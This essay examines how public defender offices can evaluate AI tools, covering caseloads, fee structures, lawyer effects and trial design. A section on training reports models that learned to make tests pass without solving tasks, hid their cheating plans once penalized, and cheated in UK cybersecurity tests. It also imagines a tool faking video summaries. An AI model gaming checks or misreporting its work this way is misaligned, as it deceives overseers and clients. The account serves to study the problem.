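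The results may not apply to serious cases or to the United States. The official report, *The public defence solicitors office* (2001), covers only cases heard without a jury. Scottish appeal judges had long been wary of shorter sentences for guilty pleas, while an American defendant who pleads guilty early may get a much shorter sentence.

### Less work can also slow a case down

Low effort doesn't always make cases shorter, so an office can't rely on speed as a warning sign. Scotland's experience with private lawyers shows this. In 1999, the country stopped paying them for each task in minor cases and introduced a fixed payment, £500 in the main local courts. The payment covered everything from a plea of not guilty to the first half hour of a trial. The government set it low enough to cut spending by about a fifth.

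*When paying the piper gets the 'wrong' tune* (Tata and Stephen, 2007) combined court and payment records with interviews of lawyers and prosecutors. Specialist firms took on far more cases, and their incomes recovered within about three years. Many lawyers stopped paying for interviews with prosecution witnesses, which had been the defense's main way to learn how strong the evidence was. One lawyer said a client who deserved half an hour would now get three minutes.

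Yet cases ended later on balance. The share that ended at the first hearing fell from 59.7% to 56.9%, and the share that ended at the second, before trial, rose. This happened because a lawyer earned the £500 only if the client first pleaded not guilty, and a trial took much more work for little more money. One lawyer said the most economical approach was to plead everybody not guilty at first and then guilty at the second hearing.

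Lawyers prepared less in both places, but cases ended faster in North Carolina and more slowly in Scotland because the lawyers were paid at different points in a case. An office whose average case got longer might conclude that its lawyers were fighting harder when they were only waiting for the fee.

### How many hours a case needs

Workload standards try to set a minimum number of hours per case. The best known, the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (RAND, 2023), reviewed 17 earlier state studies and then asked a panel of 33 experienced defense lawyers how long each type of case takes to do properly. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own until they roughly agree. The results range from 13.5 hours for a probation or parole violation to 286 hours for a felony punishable by life without parole.

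An office calculates a lawyer's yearly caseload by dividing the lawyer's working hours for the year by the hours per case. A year of 52 forty-hour weeks has 2,080 working hours.

| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per year, if the lawyer does nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| Felony with possible life without parole | 286 | 7 |

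Most lawyers handle a mix of cases. A lawyer with 60 probation violations, 20 low-level felonies and two life cases would need 810 + 700 + 572 = 2,082 hours, so those 82 clients would fill the year. Even that estimate is generous, because it leaves no time for vacation, illness or training. With 1,600 hours for casework, the limit for low-level felonies falls from 59 to about 46.

By this standard, one lawyer could not handle a normal caseload in a year. Abrams and Goonetilleke cite a national survey in which public defenders were assigned an average of 370 cases each in 2007. Even if all 370 had been probation violations, the lightest type of case, each defender would have needed nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

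The panel's estimates are good evidence that a lawyer with 370 cases must leave out work that experienced colleagues consider necessary. The estimates don't measure how much clients lose as a result, because nobody compared clients who got the recommended hours with clients who did not. North Carolina's appointed lawyers averaged 3.3 hours on ordinary misdemeanors, about a quarter of the lowest figure in the national study, yet more than half of the misdemeanor cases there ended in dismissal. The flat-fee results suggest that cutting hours from that low level does harm, but they don't show how much a client would gain from ten more hours.

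Defense lawyers also have an interest in a high number because it supports their case for more staff. But they know the work, and a panel of county budget officials would be no more neutral.

### What overloaded lawyers leave out

For *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing*, Brink, Charles and colleagues (2025) visited nine counties, surveyed chief public defenders, and held focus groups with lawyers, former clients and clients' families. Lawyers said they often could not meet clients, finish reviewing the prosecution's evidence, investigate, file motions or prepare for trial. They delayed or skipped work for some clients to make time for others.

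None of the 33 offices that supplied verified staffing figures had the recommended number of investigators, social workers and other support staff. Their lawyers therefore spent time filing paperwork, requesting records, drafting simple motions and doing the first review of evidence. An AI tool could take over much of this work, but not the witness visits that were also going undone.

Public defender offices typically had 20% to 45% fewer lawyers than the local prosecutor. This probably overstates the shortage, because prosecutors also handle cases in which the defendant has retained or appointed counsel. The lawyers' own accounts are stronger evidence, but they come from people who want bigger budgets. The study also recommends that the state adopt the national standards, which Brink helped write. Data on public defense caseloads would help, but the state doesn't collect any.

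The worst examples combine a heavy caseload with a flat fee. Citing a published report, former San Francisco district attorney Chesa Boudin told Marketplace that a private firm with a flat-fee contract in San Benito County spent less than five minutes with each client, filed no motions and took no cases to trial.

### Do higher caseloads cause worse results?

It is hard to prove that high caseloads lead to worse lawyering, even though it seems obvious. A lawyer who persuades every client to plead guilty in the first week can carry many more cases than one who investigates, so bad lawyering can cause high caseloads as well as result from them. Supervisors may also give the most cases to their best lawyers, which would make high caseloads look harmless.

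In Iyengar's federal study, higher caseloads were associated with longer sentences for public defenders' clients and shorter sentences for appointed lawyers' clients. The shorter sentences more likely reflect which lawyers attract a lot of work than any benefit of being busy.

The North Carolina study is much stronger, but it measures the effect of pay rather than caseload. The number of cases in the pilot counties did not change, and the estimated 17% rise in cases per lawyer was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study shows that clients do worse when lawyers put in less effort. An overloaded lawyer has less time for each client, so similar harm is likely, but an overloaded lawyer who cares about the work may cut different tasks than one who has lost the financial incentive to do it.

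A more convincing test would use sudden changes in caseload that are unrelated to the lawyer. When a public defender in California quits, for example, colleagues take over the open cases, often for months. Researchers could compare how those colleagues' existing clients fared before and after the resignation, as long as it did not reflect wider problems in the office.

### Keeping the same lawyer

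Some offices save time by assigning different lawyers to different stages of a case, with one for the preliminary hearing and another for the trial. The lawyers spend less time running between courtrooms, but each has to learn the case from the file. The American Bar Association recommends instead that one lawyer handle the case from beginning to end.

In 2015–2016, Philadelphia's public defender began letting clients charged with less serious felonies keep their lawyer when a trial was postponed. The office made the change in stages, so Abrams and Goonetilleke could compare cases under the old and new systems. They found no evidence that the change reduced convictions or shortened incarceration.

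The article suggests several reasons why the benefit might be missing. A new lawyer may notice something the first one overlooked. Lawyers who handle one stage all day get good at it and come to know the judges. Or the staff may have been too overworked to use what they learned about a client. That last explanation is doubtful for Philadelphia, because a 2024 report cited in the article found that only six of 66 Pennsylvania offices, including Philadelphia's, had staffing above current standards. But staffing may have been worse at the time of the change.

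The result does not show that continuity is useless. The change affected only clients whose trials were postponed, and they still met other lawyers at earlier stages. The researchers also could not measure clients' views or lawyers' job satisfaction. If continuity leads experienced lawyers to stay, its main benefit could appear years later and in other clients' cases.

The study still gives an office reason to ask what else it could buy with the money it would spend on continuity. If keeping one lawyer on a case means that lawyer spends two hours waiting in courtrooms, two hours of an investigator's work might help the client more.

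### Where the hours saved by AI go

An AI tool that searches video for the lawyer saves time without any loss to the client, provided it doesn't miss anything. What happens to the saved time is a harder question.

Suppose a lawyer has 1,600 hours a year for casework and 100 clients, or 16 hours per client. Six of those hours go to video and paperwork, and ten to visits, investigation, bargaining and court. A tool cuts the six hours to two. The office can then keep the caseload at 100, or raise it to 133 and still give each client ten hours of the other work. It could also raise the caseload to 160 because the county board expects the tool to make lawyers much faster, but each client would then get only eight hours of the other work.

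| Clients per lawyer | Hours of other work per client | Total hours the tool saves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 400 |
| 133 | 10 | 532 |
| 160 | 8 | **640** |

The tool saves four hours on every case, so the total hours saved rise with the number of cases. Ranking the choices by that total would put the third one first, even though it gives each client two hours less of a lawyer's attention than before the office bought the tool.

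The middle choice may be reasonable. If the extra 33 people would otherwise have waited in jail for a lawyer, they gain a great deal and the first 100 lose nothing. But an office should make that choice deliberately. A vendor's report of hours saved per case won't show which choice it made, because the figure is four in every row.

Which choice an office or lawyer makes will depend largely on money. A lawyer on a flat fee can use the saved time to take more cases, as Scottish firms did when they cut back on preparation. A lawyer on North Carolina's old hourly rate would lose $220 per case by using the tool and billing honestly, and so would have little reason to buy it. A salaried defender gains nothing directly either way, but the county decides how many lawyers to hire. About half of California's chief public defenders had already compared their caseloads with the national standards and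 found they needed far more lawyers. A county that doesn't want to pay for them could argue that the tool makes them unnecessary.

The same argument could be used to weaken the standards. The 33 experts estimated hours for lawyers using the technology of the early 2020s, and some of their figures for reviewing evidence will soon be too high, if they aren't already. It would be sensible to re-estimate the hours for each task. If a county instead cut every figure by a quarter, it would also cut the time for talking to the client, which no tool has made faster.

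An office that wants to know whether a tool helps defendants should track caseloads and the hours spent on client meetings and investigation, before and after it buys the tool. It should also report speed separately for each kind of disposition, because a faster dismissal nearly always helps the defendant and a faster plea may not. It should pay particular attention to the share of cases that end on the day the lawyer and client first meet. That share rose by more than a third in North Carolina, while the average reported time per case fell by only 25 minutes.

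## Separating the tool's effect from the case, the judge and the lawyer

Suppose an office buys an AI tool in January, and by December the office's dismissal rate has risen from 50% to 54%. The tool may be the reason, but the county may also have elected a more lenient prosecutor that year, or two of the office's best lawyers may have come back from leave. Even an office that tracks the right results can't tell from those results alone whether the tool is worth its price.

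Evaluations rarely face this problem because they rarely measure how a tool affects clients. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence from the United Kingdom, found no UK study of how AI affected the people in whose cases it was used. Evaluators had relied on users' reports of time saved and satisfaction. Research on individual lawyers has measured their effects on clients, and it gives an idea of how large an effect a tool could plausibly have.

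### How much one lawyer matters

Mikdash and colleagues measured how much appointed lawyers change the chance of a dismissal in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. For misdemeanors, the county appoints eligible lawyers in alphabetical order, so a defendant gets whoever is next.

The researchers removed cases where something other than the rotation might have determined the lawyer. They dropped cases in which a judge had overruled the list, which judges could do before 2015. They also dropped defendants with Hispanic surnames, who might have asked for a Spanish-speaking lawyer, and assault charges, which often come with felonies that some of the lawyers can't take. After they excluded lawyers with few cases, 20,895 charges from 2013 to 2022 and 180 lawyers remained. About 53% of the charges ended in dismissal or acquittal, and 33% in a jail sentence.

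They then estimated each lawyer's value-added, the part of a result due to the lawyer after allowing for the mix of cases. They predicted each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of charge, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. For a charge with a 40% chance of dismissal, the lawyer got +0.6 if it was dismissed and −0.4 if it wasn't. A lawyer's raw score for a given month was the average of these numbers over all other months, so no case counted toward the score used to explain it. They then pulled each score toward the average, most strongly for lawyers with few cases, whose scores depend more on luck.

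Comparing charges in the same court and month accounts for most differences between judges. The rotation seems to have worked, since defendants' charges and records did not predict who got a better lawyer.

A lawyer one standard deviation above average (better than about 84% of the others) raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points. The gap in the chance of dismissal between lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles was 6 points. Clients of a lawyer one standard deviation above average were also 0.8 points less likely to get a jail sentence, but their sentences were not clearly shorter.

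The choice of lawyer mattered more for Black defendants: a one-standard-deviation change in lawyer made a difference of 4.2 points in their cases and 2.3 in white defendants' cases. Compared with other lawyers, the top tenth raised dismissals by 6 to 9 points more for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers found no sign that these lawyers did so by filing more motions or going to trial more often, though the estimates for motions are imprecise. The extra dismissals came before trial, mainly on charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct. This suggests the lawyers were skilled at dealing with prosecutors, which a tool that drafts motions would not help with.

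Experience and law school barely helped identify the better lawyers. More experienced lawyers and graduates of the top 20 law schools scored slightly worse. Twenty more years of experience was associated with a dismissal rate only about 0.1 points lower. Experience, law school and race together explain about 8% of the variation in lawyers' scores. If the best lawyers in an office adopt a tool first, adjusting for their experience will therefore not remove the advantage they already had.

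Abrams and Yoon's earlier study, *The Luck of the Draw* (2007), compared 76 lawyers in a Las Vegas public defender's office. The office had begun assigning felony cases at random after a scandal. In 1996, the Nevada Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Roberto Miranda, who was on death row, because his inexperienced public defender had done poor work. The county later paid Miranda $5 million. Under the new system, supervisors assigned lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which defendants would appear.

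In 11,866 Las Vegas cases from 2003 to 2005, 39% of clients went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 points lower for a lawyer near the top of the ranking than for one near the bottom. Ten more years in the office was associated with sentences 1.2 months shorter, against an average of 7.2 months. But the chance of incarceration was only 1.7 points lower, so experience explains little of the 14-point gap. Experience may have helped more in Las Vegas than in Austin because Austin's lawyers averaged 21 years of experience and had probably already learned most of what practice can teach.

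### Luck in a lawyer's record

Small caseloads make lawyers look more different than they are. If each of n cases has a chance p of dismissal, luck typically moves the observed dismissal rate by

**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

The average Austin lawyer had 116 charges, so the standard deviation in that lawyer's dismissal rate from chance alone is √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 116), or 4.6 points, nearly twice the 2.4-point spread in quality. An average lawyer would have about a 1-in-20 chance of a dismissal rate below 44% or above 62%. A supervisor who saw either number on a dashboard would probably blame or praise the lawyer.

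To correct for luck, researchers keep only part of each lawyer's difference from the average:

**Share to keep = true spread² ÷ (true spread² + spread from luck²)**

With these numbers, the share is 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + 4.6²), or about 21%. So a lawyer whose dismissal rate is 10 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. The lawyer would need about 1,730 charges, 15 times the average lawyer's number, for the spread due to luck to fall to half the true spread.

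The 2.4 points reported for Austin already include this kind of correction. The table shows the spread before and after the correction, alongside the spread that luck alone would produce.

| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average charges per lawyer | 116 | 39 | 77 |
| Spread that luck alone would produce | 4.6 points | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Spread before correction | 4.5 points | 9.1 points | 6.2 points |
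| Spread after correction | 2.4 points | 4.2 points | 2.3 points |

For all defendants together, the uncorrected spread is no larger than luck would produce, so the true spread could well be below 2.4 points. This is only a rough check, because the study's adjustments for charge, court and month remove some of the luck. The result on jail sentences is the best evidence that the lawyers really differ, because it links a lawyer's score from other months to what happened to new clients.

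The same caution applies to Las Vegas, where lawyers had 156 cases each on average. Luck alone would put the top and bottom of the ranking about 10 points apart, so the 14-point gap probably overstates the real difference. Abrams and Yoon still firmly rejected the idea that all 76 lawyers were equally good.

### How many cases a test needs

A tool that made every lawyer one standard deviation better would be a great success, but few offices could detect the improvement. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

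**n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the dismissal rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 reflects the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 53% to 55.4% would require about 6,800 cases in each group, or 13,600 in total.

In practice, the test would need more cases than this, because an office would normally give the tool to some lawyers and not others, and each lawyer's skill affects all of that lawyer's cases. With 116 cases per lawyer, each group would need about 8,600 cases, or 74 lawyers. If the lawyers given the tool used it in only half their cases, the average gain would fall to 1.2 points and the number of cases needed would roughly quadruple.

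Researchers can reduce the number of cases they need by predicting part of each result in advance. If the charge, the criminal record and the court explain a fifth of the variation in dismissals, the study needs a fifth fewer cases. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) explores using language models to make comparisons more precise, and one of its tests uses data on 1,003 drug defendants in Washington, D.C.

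No such refinement will make up for a small office's lack of cases. An office with 1,000 cases a year, half of them handled with the tool, could reliably detect only a gain of about 9 points or more, which is larger than the 6-point gap between lawyers near the top and near the bottom of Austin's ranking. It would have to pool its data with other offices or test something easier to measure.

### What past records leave out

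Training and testing the tool on old cases is not a full substitute for an experiment, because a court file records only the result of the choice the client made. If he pleaded guilty, nobody knows what a jury would have done, and if he went to trial, the file seldom includes the offer he refused. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

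Court records also leave out most of the bargaining. For a year, the district attorney's office in Durham County, North Carolina, logged its plea negotiations for a research project. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *One year Durham Plea Tracker Report* (2023) found that defense lawyers asked for changes to the first offer in 183 of 325 cases and got at least some of them about four times out of five. An ordinary court record would show only the final plea, so a tool trained on such records could not learn which requests work.

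Suppose an office's lawyers took 100 of 1,000 robbery cases to trial and won 40. A tool trained on those verdicts would estimate the next client's chance of acquittal at 40%. But the lawyers may have chosen those 100 cases because they had met the alibi witnesses and believed them, which no database records. The 900 clients who pleaded guilty might have won only 10% of the time at trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes situations in which the decision-maker knew things that the data don't contain. It can derive only a range of possible answers unless it assumes that this private knowledge made no difference.

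Updating a tool with new cases can make the problem worse. If clients follow its advice, the new verdicts will come only from clients it predicted would probably win. Each win will make the tool more confident, and it will get no evidence about the winnable cases in which it wrongly recommended a plea. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model is retrained only on the cases it accepted, all of which are successes, and becomes as confident as its settings allow.

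A tool trained on past cases would also learn the bias in them. In Austin, Black defendants had their cases dismissed more often than white defendants, but they were also sentenced to jail more often (36% compared with 31%). A tool trained on these sentences would treat that difference as normal, as would one trained on past plea offers. It would also learn mostly from average lawyers, although the best lawyers got many more of their Black clients' cases dismissed. It could therefore treat a case that a top lawyer would win as an ordinary loss.

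Medicine offers a partial remedy. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients for whom treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores a model against the real outcome when it is known and otherwise against experts' best guesses. A defense office could likewise ask several experienced lawyers who did not handle the case how a trial would probably have ended. Their guesses would be imperfect, so the office should report results based on them separately from results based on real verdicts.

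### How adjustment for case mix can be gamed

An office that can't assign a tool at random will usually adjust for case mix by calculating the expected result for a lawyer's cases and using the difference between the actual and expected results as the score. Whoever enters the case data can then raise the score without helping any client.

Suppose an office expects dismissals in 65% of cases with weak evidence and 40% of cases with strong evidence, and lawyers label their own cases. A lawyer with 60 weak cases and 40 strong ones should get 39 + 16 = 55 dismissals. She gets 50, so her score, actual minus expected dismissals, is −5. If she relabels 30 of the weak cases as strong, the expected number falls to 47.5 and her score rises to +2.5. An AI tool could likewise learn to overstate the strength of the evidence if developers trained it on the adjusted score and let it summarize the evidence.

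Heart surgery is the best-known example. Around 1990, New York began publishing surgeons' death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. New York hospitals then recorded some risk factors, such as chronic lung disease, far more often. Some of this was probably better record-keeping, but it also improved surgeons' adjusted death rates. In 2003, the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues reported that the published ratings had led surgeons in the two states to operate on healthier patients, and that results had worsened for sicker ones. A lawyer judged this way could avoid clients whose cases are harder than they look in the data.

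It is safest to adjust for facts that someone outside the defense recorded before the lawyer took the case, such as the original charge. Adjusting for the final charge would hide some of a lawyer's success, because a lawyer who got a felony reduced to a misdemeanor would seem to have had an easy case. Mikdash and colleagues had to leave felonies out because Travis County assigned lawyers by the original charge level, but its felony data showed only the final level.

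People can also manipulate random assignment. U.S. bankruptcy courts are supposed to pick at random the trustee who examines a debtor's finances. *Manipulating Random Assignment* found that in Chicago and New York, some trustees got substantially different kinds of cases from others, and presents evidence that lawyers caused this through strategic timing. An office that assigns cases by rotation should check regularly that lawyers with and without the tool are getting similar cases.

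### Effects on other defendants

The calculations so far have assumed that a tool affects only the client whose lawyer uses it, but helping that client can hurt a codefendant. Suppose two men face the same robbery charge and each expects eight years. One man's lawyer uses a tool that recommends offering testimony early. That man testifies against the other and gets four years, while the other gets 11. The tool shortened its user's sentence by four years and lengthened the other man's by three, but comparing the two sentences would suggest that it saved its user seven years.

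If both lawyers had the tool, both clients would rush to testify, but the prosecutor would need only one of them. One would get 4 years and the other 11, so the average sentence would fall by half a year, from 8 years to 7.5, which is far less than the comparison suggested. The recommendation may still be right for the client, to whom the lawyer owes loyalty, but a state that pays for both men's lawyers should count both sentences.

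Prosecutors may also adapt once many defense lawyers use the same tool. A few lawyers who spot weak prosecution cases and refuse poor offers can get good results, because the prosecutor would rather settle than spend a week on a trial. If every lawyer did this, the prosecutor could not try all the cases. Offers might then improve for everyone, including clients whose lawyers don't have the tool. Prosecutors could also file more charges, or make worse first offers because they expect the defense to ask for changes. A small pilot can't show which of these would happen, and a comparison of lawyers within one courthouse could miss the change if offers shifted both for lawyers who use the tool and for those who don't.

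### Introducing a tool at random

A randomized trial could address many of these problems, much as the alternating work schedules did in the study of bail lawyers in Pittsburgh. Public defense can accommodate such trials. Stanford Impact Labs' *Transforming Access to Justice* describes one in Los Angeles that tests whether adding trained non-lawyer advocates to public defenders' teams affects pretrial detention, sentences, dismissals and the use of social services. There are fewer precedents for AI. The review *Man and machine* (2026) identifies one field experiment as the first to randomize whether judges saw an AI risk assessment.

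The simplest design would turn the tool on or off at random for each case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why that can mislead when people adapt to a tool. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, mostly in medicine, and only 51 of the trials dealt with adaptation. An invented example with a video tool shows the problem:

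| Lawyer's experience with the tool | Illegal searches found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 50 |
| Is using it for the first time | 60 |
| Has used it for months | 55 |
| Has used it for months but lacks it in this case | 45 |

Lawyers who found 50 searches before they had the tool find 60 with it at first. They then stop watching closely, and the count falls to 55 with the tool and 45 when it is off. A trial that switched the tool on and off by case would eventually compare 55 with 45 and report a benefit of 10, twice the real one. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing people instead, so that some users have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop at staggered times.

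*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large trial of this general type, which randomized 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group got an AI legal assistant and training on how to use it, another got the assistant and only a general technology course, and the control group got only the course. Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course, so a trial that gives access without specific training may underestimate a tool. To keep the control group from borrowing access, the researchers banned sharing and checked login records. According to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, strong interest led them to draw a second random assignment in April 2024.

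At the median level of exposure, districts resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. But the court data were only at the district level, so it was impossible to tell which judges had closed the extra cases. Closing more cases also does not prove that the decisions were better.

A state could adapt this approach for defense lawyers. A lottery would first divide the participating offices into two groups. A quarter of the lawyers would get the tool in one group, and three-quarters would get it in the other. A second lottery would pick those lawyers, and most of the rest would get the tool on random dates over the next 18 months. Each court would assign cases by rotation, so lawyers with and without the tool would face the same judges. The researchers would count every client of a lawyer who had the tool, whether or not the lawyer opened it, and would record all plea offers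 and codefendants' results. If lawyers without the tool got different offers in one group of offices than in the other, that would suggest prosecutors had adapted to the tool.

Even this trial would miss a lot. Measuring how prosecutors respond would require dozens of offices, because every lawyer in a courthouse faces the same prosecutor. The trial would probably also miss rare disasters. If the tool raised the risk of a wrongful deportation from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, detecting the increase would take about 23,500 cases in each group. Offices that volunteer may be better staffed or more enthusiastic than the rest. The harm from a criminal record can also take ten years to appear.

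The tool may also change during the study, because the average misdemeanor charge in Austin took about a year to resolve and vendors update their models much more often. An office could freeze one version for the study, but it might then measure the effect of a product that is no longer sold. It could instead allow updates and log their dates, which would mix several versions together but better match what the office will use.

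## Training a tool on a measure, testing it on tasks and combining measures

An office can put a flawed measure in its annual report and do little harm, but the same measure can ruin a tool that developers train on it. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 versions of a letter about a plea offer, and a scoring program rates how well each one serves the client. Every letter deserves a score between 40 and 60 out of 100. The program rates 990 letters correctly but gives ten manipulative ones 40 points too many. The average rating is only 0.4 points too high, so a report that used it would be nearly right. But all ten manipulative letters score at least 80, so a tool that sends the highest-scoring letter will send one of them.

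Training repeats this kind of search many times. Developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including behavior nobody thought to forbid. Lawyers also exploit bad measures, as those on flat fees did, but they know what their work is for, and some will lose money to do it properly.

### When more training makes a tool worse

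Researchers call this problem reward over-optimization. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one large AI model to rate answers in place of people, since they needed huge numbers of ratings. They trained other models to predict the large model's ratings, then optimized a chatbot to get high predicted ratings. The predicted ratings kept rising, but the large model's actual ratings rose, peaked and then fell.

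One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The true score then roughly followed this formula:

**True gain = d × (α − β × d)**

Here d is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, α is how quickly answers improve at first, and β is how quickly errors in the predictions cancel the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, falls to zero at d = 4 and is −1.25 at d = 5.

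So a little training on an imperfect measure can help, but it is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the true score. No database records what defendants would want after good advice, so developers of a defense tool could train far past the peak while the only score they can see keeps improving.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned to cheat during real training. It was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests, and it learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program early. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for such plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating. A lawyer may therefore find nothing wrong with a tool's explanation of its advice, even if the tool took a shortcut.

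Current models still take shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five models, and all five cheated without being told to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. It treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. When asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

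The institute's cybersecurity tests don't show how often a tool doing legal work would cheat. But in a defender's office, a tool asked to summarize twelve hours of video could cheat simply by writing the summary from the police report without processing the video. The office should check some of the summaries against the recordings.

### Testing a tool on tasks

An office can test whether a tool does a specific job well, instead of judging it by how cases end. In a news release, Andrew Birrell, president of the national association of defense lawyers, mentions one such job, "catching the contradiction" in ten hours of recordings (NACDL, 2026). This is easy to test because a lawyer who knows a closed case well can mark the moments that matter, and the office can check whether the tool finds them.

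Such a test needs two numbers. Recall is the share of relevant moments that the tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged moments that are relevant. Suppose twelve hours of video contain four relevant minutes. One tool flags 40 minutes, including all four, so it has 100% recall and 10% precision. Another flags four minutes, three of them relevant, so both numbers are 75%. Most defense lawyers would rather use the first tool and watch an extra 36 minutes of video, because the minute the second tool missed might show an illegal search. But recall alone would be a bad target, because a tool could get 100% by flagging everything.

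Task tests also need much less data than trials that track case outcomes. By the usual sample-size formula, about 80 marked moments per tool would be enough to tell 60% recall from 80%, while detecting a realistic change in dismissals takes thousands of cases.

### A search test built from defenders' questions

The most realistic public test of this kind is for legal search. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it with New Jersey's public defender while developing the office's search engine. They had first tried Google's NotebookLM, a chatbot that answers questions from documents it is given. Experienced defenders asked it 100 questions, and 66% of the answers had problems, such as invented citations, missed legal distinctions or missing information. The team also considered searching all case law but worried about returning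 decisions that higher courts had since overturned. They chose to search the office's own briefs and guidance instead.

Defenders then tried the search engine with queries like the ones they use at work. Some typed a rule number, such as "803(c)(27)", and others asked whether tinted car windows are legal in New Jersey. Because the office's documents are confidential, the researchers made a public version with 170 of these queries and 96,032 paragraphs from court briefs and official directives. They marked 543 paragraphs as relevant to at least one query.

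The main score is the share of a query's relevant paragraphs that appear in the first five results. Eight standard search models scored between 19.3% and 37.1%. The office's own system did worst on queries phrased as keywords, returning unhelpful results 38% of the time. The models also had trouble with "reverse 404(b)" evidence, which the defense uses to point to someone else's past acts. They returned only paragraphs about the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors typically use against the defendant.

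Stammbach and colleagues also tried to improve four smaller models by training them on existing legal search datasets. One dataset uses bar exam questions, and the other links quotations in court opinions to the text around them. Training on the bar exam questions raised the score on that dataset by 1.7 points, but training on either dataset lowered scores on the defenders' queries. The researchers suspect the datasets are too different from defenders' work. Reporting only the bar exam score would have hidden the decline on defenders' queries.

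To make the training data more realistic, the researchers taught a model to write queries in the style of real defenders, filtered out the poor ones, and added a short legal analysis to each of the rest. Training on this data raised one small model's score from 27.4% to 36.3%, almost as high as a much larger model's.

These percentages are not exact. An independent reviewer with law school experience agreed only moderately with the researchers about which paragraphs were relevant, mostly because the reviewer accepted more borderline ones. The researchers also used AI to narrow down the paragraphs they read, so relevant ones that the AI filtered out don't count as misses. The test also covers only models that search once, and an AI agent that reads the results, rephrases the question and tries again could do much better.

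### A tool that spots the problem and still recommends charges

A tool can find the right fact without giving good advice, as shown by the memos that Pulvino and colleagues had ChatGPT write from police reports in a study published in a Columbia University law journal. The researchers took 20 real reports on shoplifting and drug offenses and made a second version of each with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to a serious constitutional violation. They then asked for prosecution and defense memos, using both short and detailed instructions. Each memo came with a score for how strongly it favored filing charges, with 50 as the balance point.

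The average score was above 50 for nearly every report and dropped below 50 only when the flaw was serious. Writing for the prosecution instead of the defense raised the score by only 6.6 points. With detailed instructions, the model often mentioned the flaw in its memo, so it would have done fairly well on a test of whether it detected the flaw, but it barely lowered the score unless the flaw was severe.

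The study is weaker evidence about defense tools than it first appears. The defense instructions were meant to show what a defense lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score could be a correct forecast. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is years out of date, and current models may not lean as far or even in the same direction. But an office could easily repeat the test on any tool it is considering, using its own closed cases and asking clearly what the client should do.

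### What task accuracy misses

An accurate tool does nothing for clients if lawyers don't use it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The lawyers had said they were interested, and the software's predictions were more accurate than theirs on a quiz, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. Some didn't trust it because it lacked information they had. Others doubted it was worth changing how they worked.

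A rough formula connects accuracy to results:

**Clients helped = share of cases with the tool × share with something to find × extra share found × chance that it changes the result**

Suppose lawyers use a video tool in half their cases, and one case in ten contains a moment that could matter. Lawyers alone find 50% of these moments, and with the tool they find 90%. A quarter of the extra moments found lead to a better result. The tool then helps 5 clients in 1,000 (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.005). Raising the share found with the tool to 95% would help about 5.6 in 1,000, while getting lawyers to use the original tool in every case would help 10.

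Task scores don't measure these other factors, and neither does praise for saving time. Stammbach and Henderson report that New Jersey's public defender, Jennifer Sellitti, described the search engine as a significant time saver. It may well save time, but clients benefit only if lawyers use that time or the better briefs to help them.

### One case through all the measures

A tool that finds every relevant fact still needs a way to compare the client's options. Suppose a man who is not a U.S. citizen is in jail on a felony charge. He can plead guilty to the felony today and go home, but he will probably be deported. He can plead guilty to a misdemeanor in two weeks, serve 60 days in jail including those two weeks, and stay in the country. Or he can wait 120 days in jail for a trial with a 50% chance of conviction and a one-year sentence if he loses.

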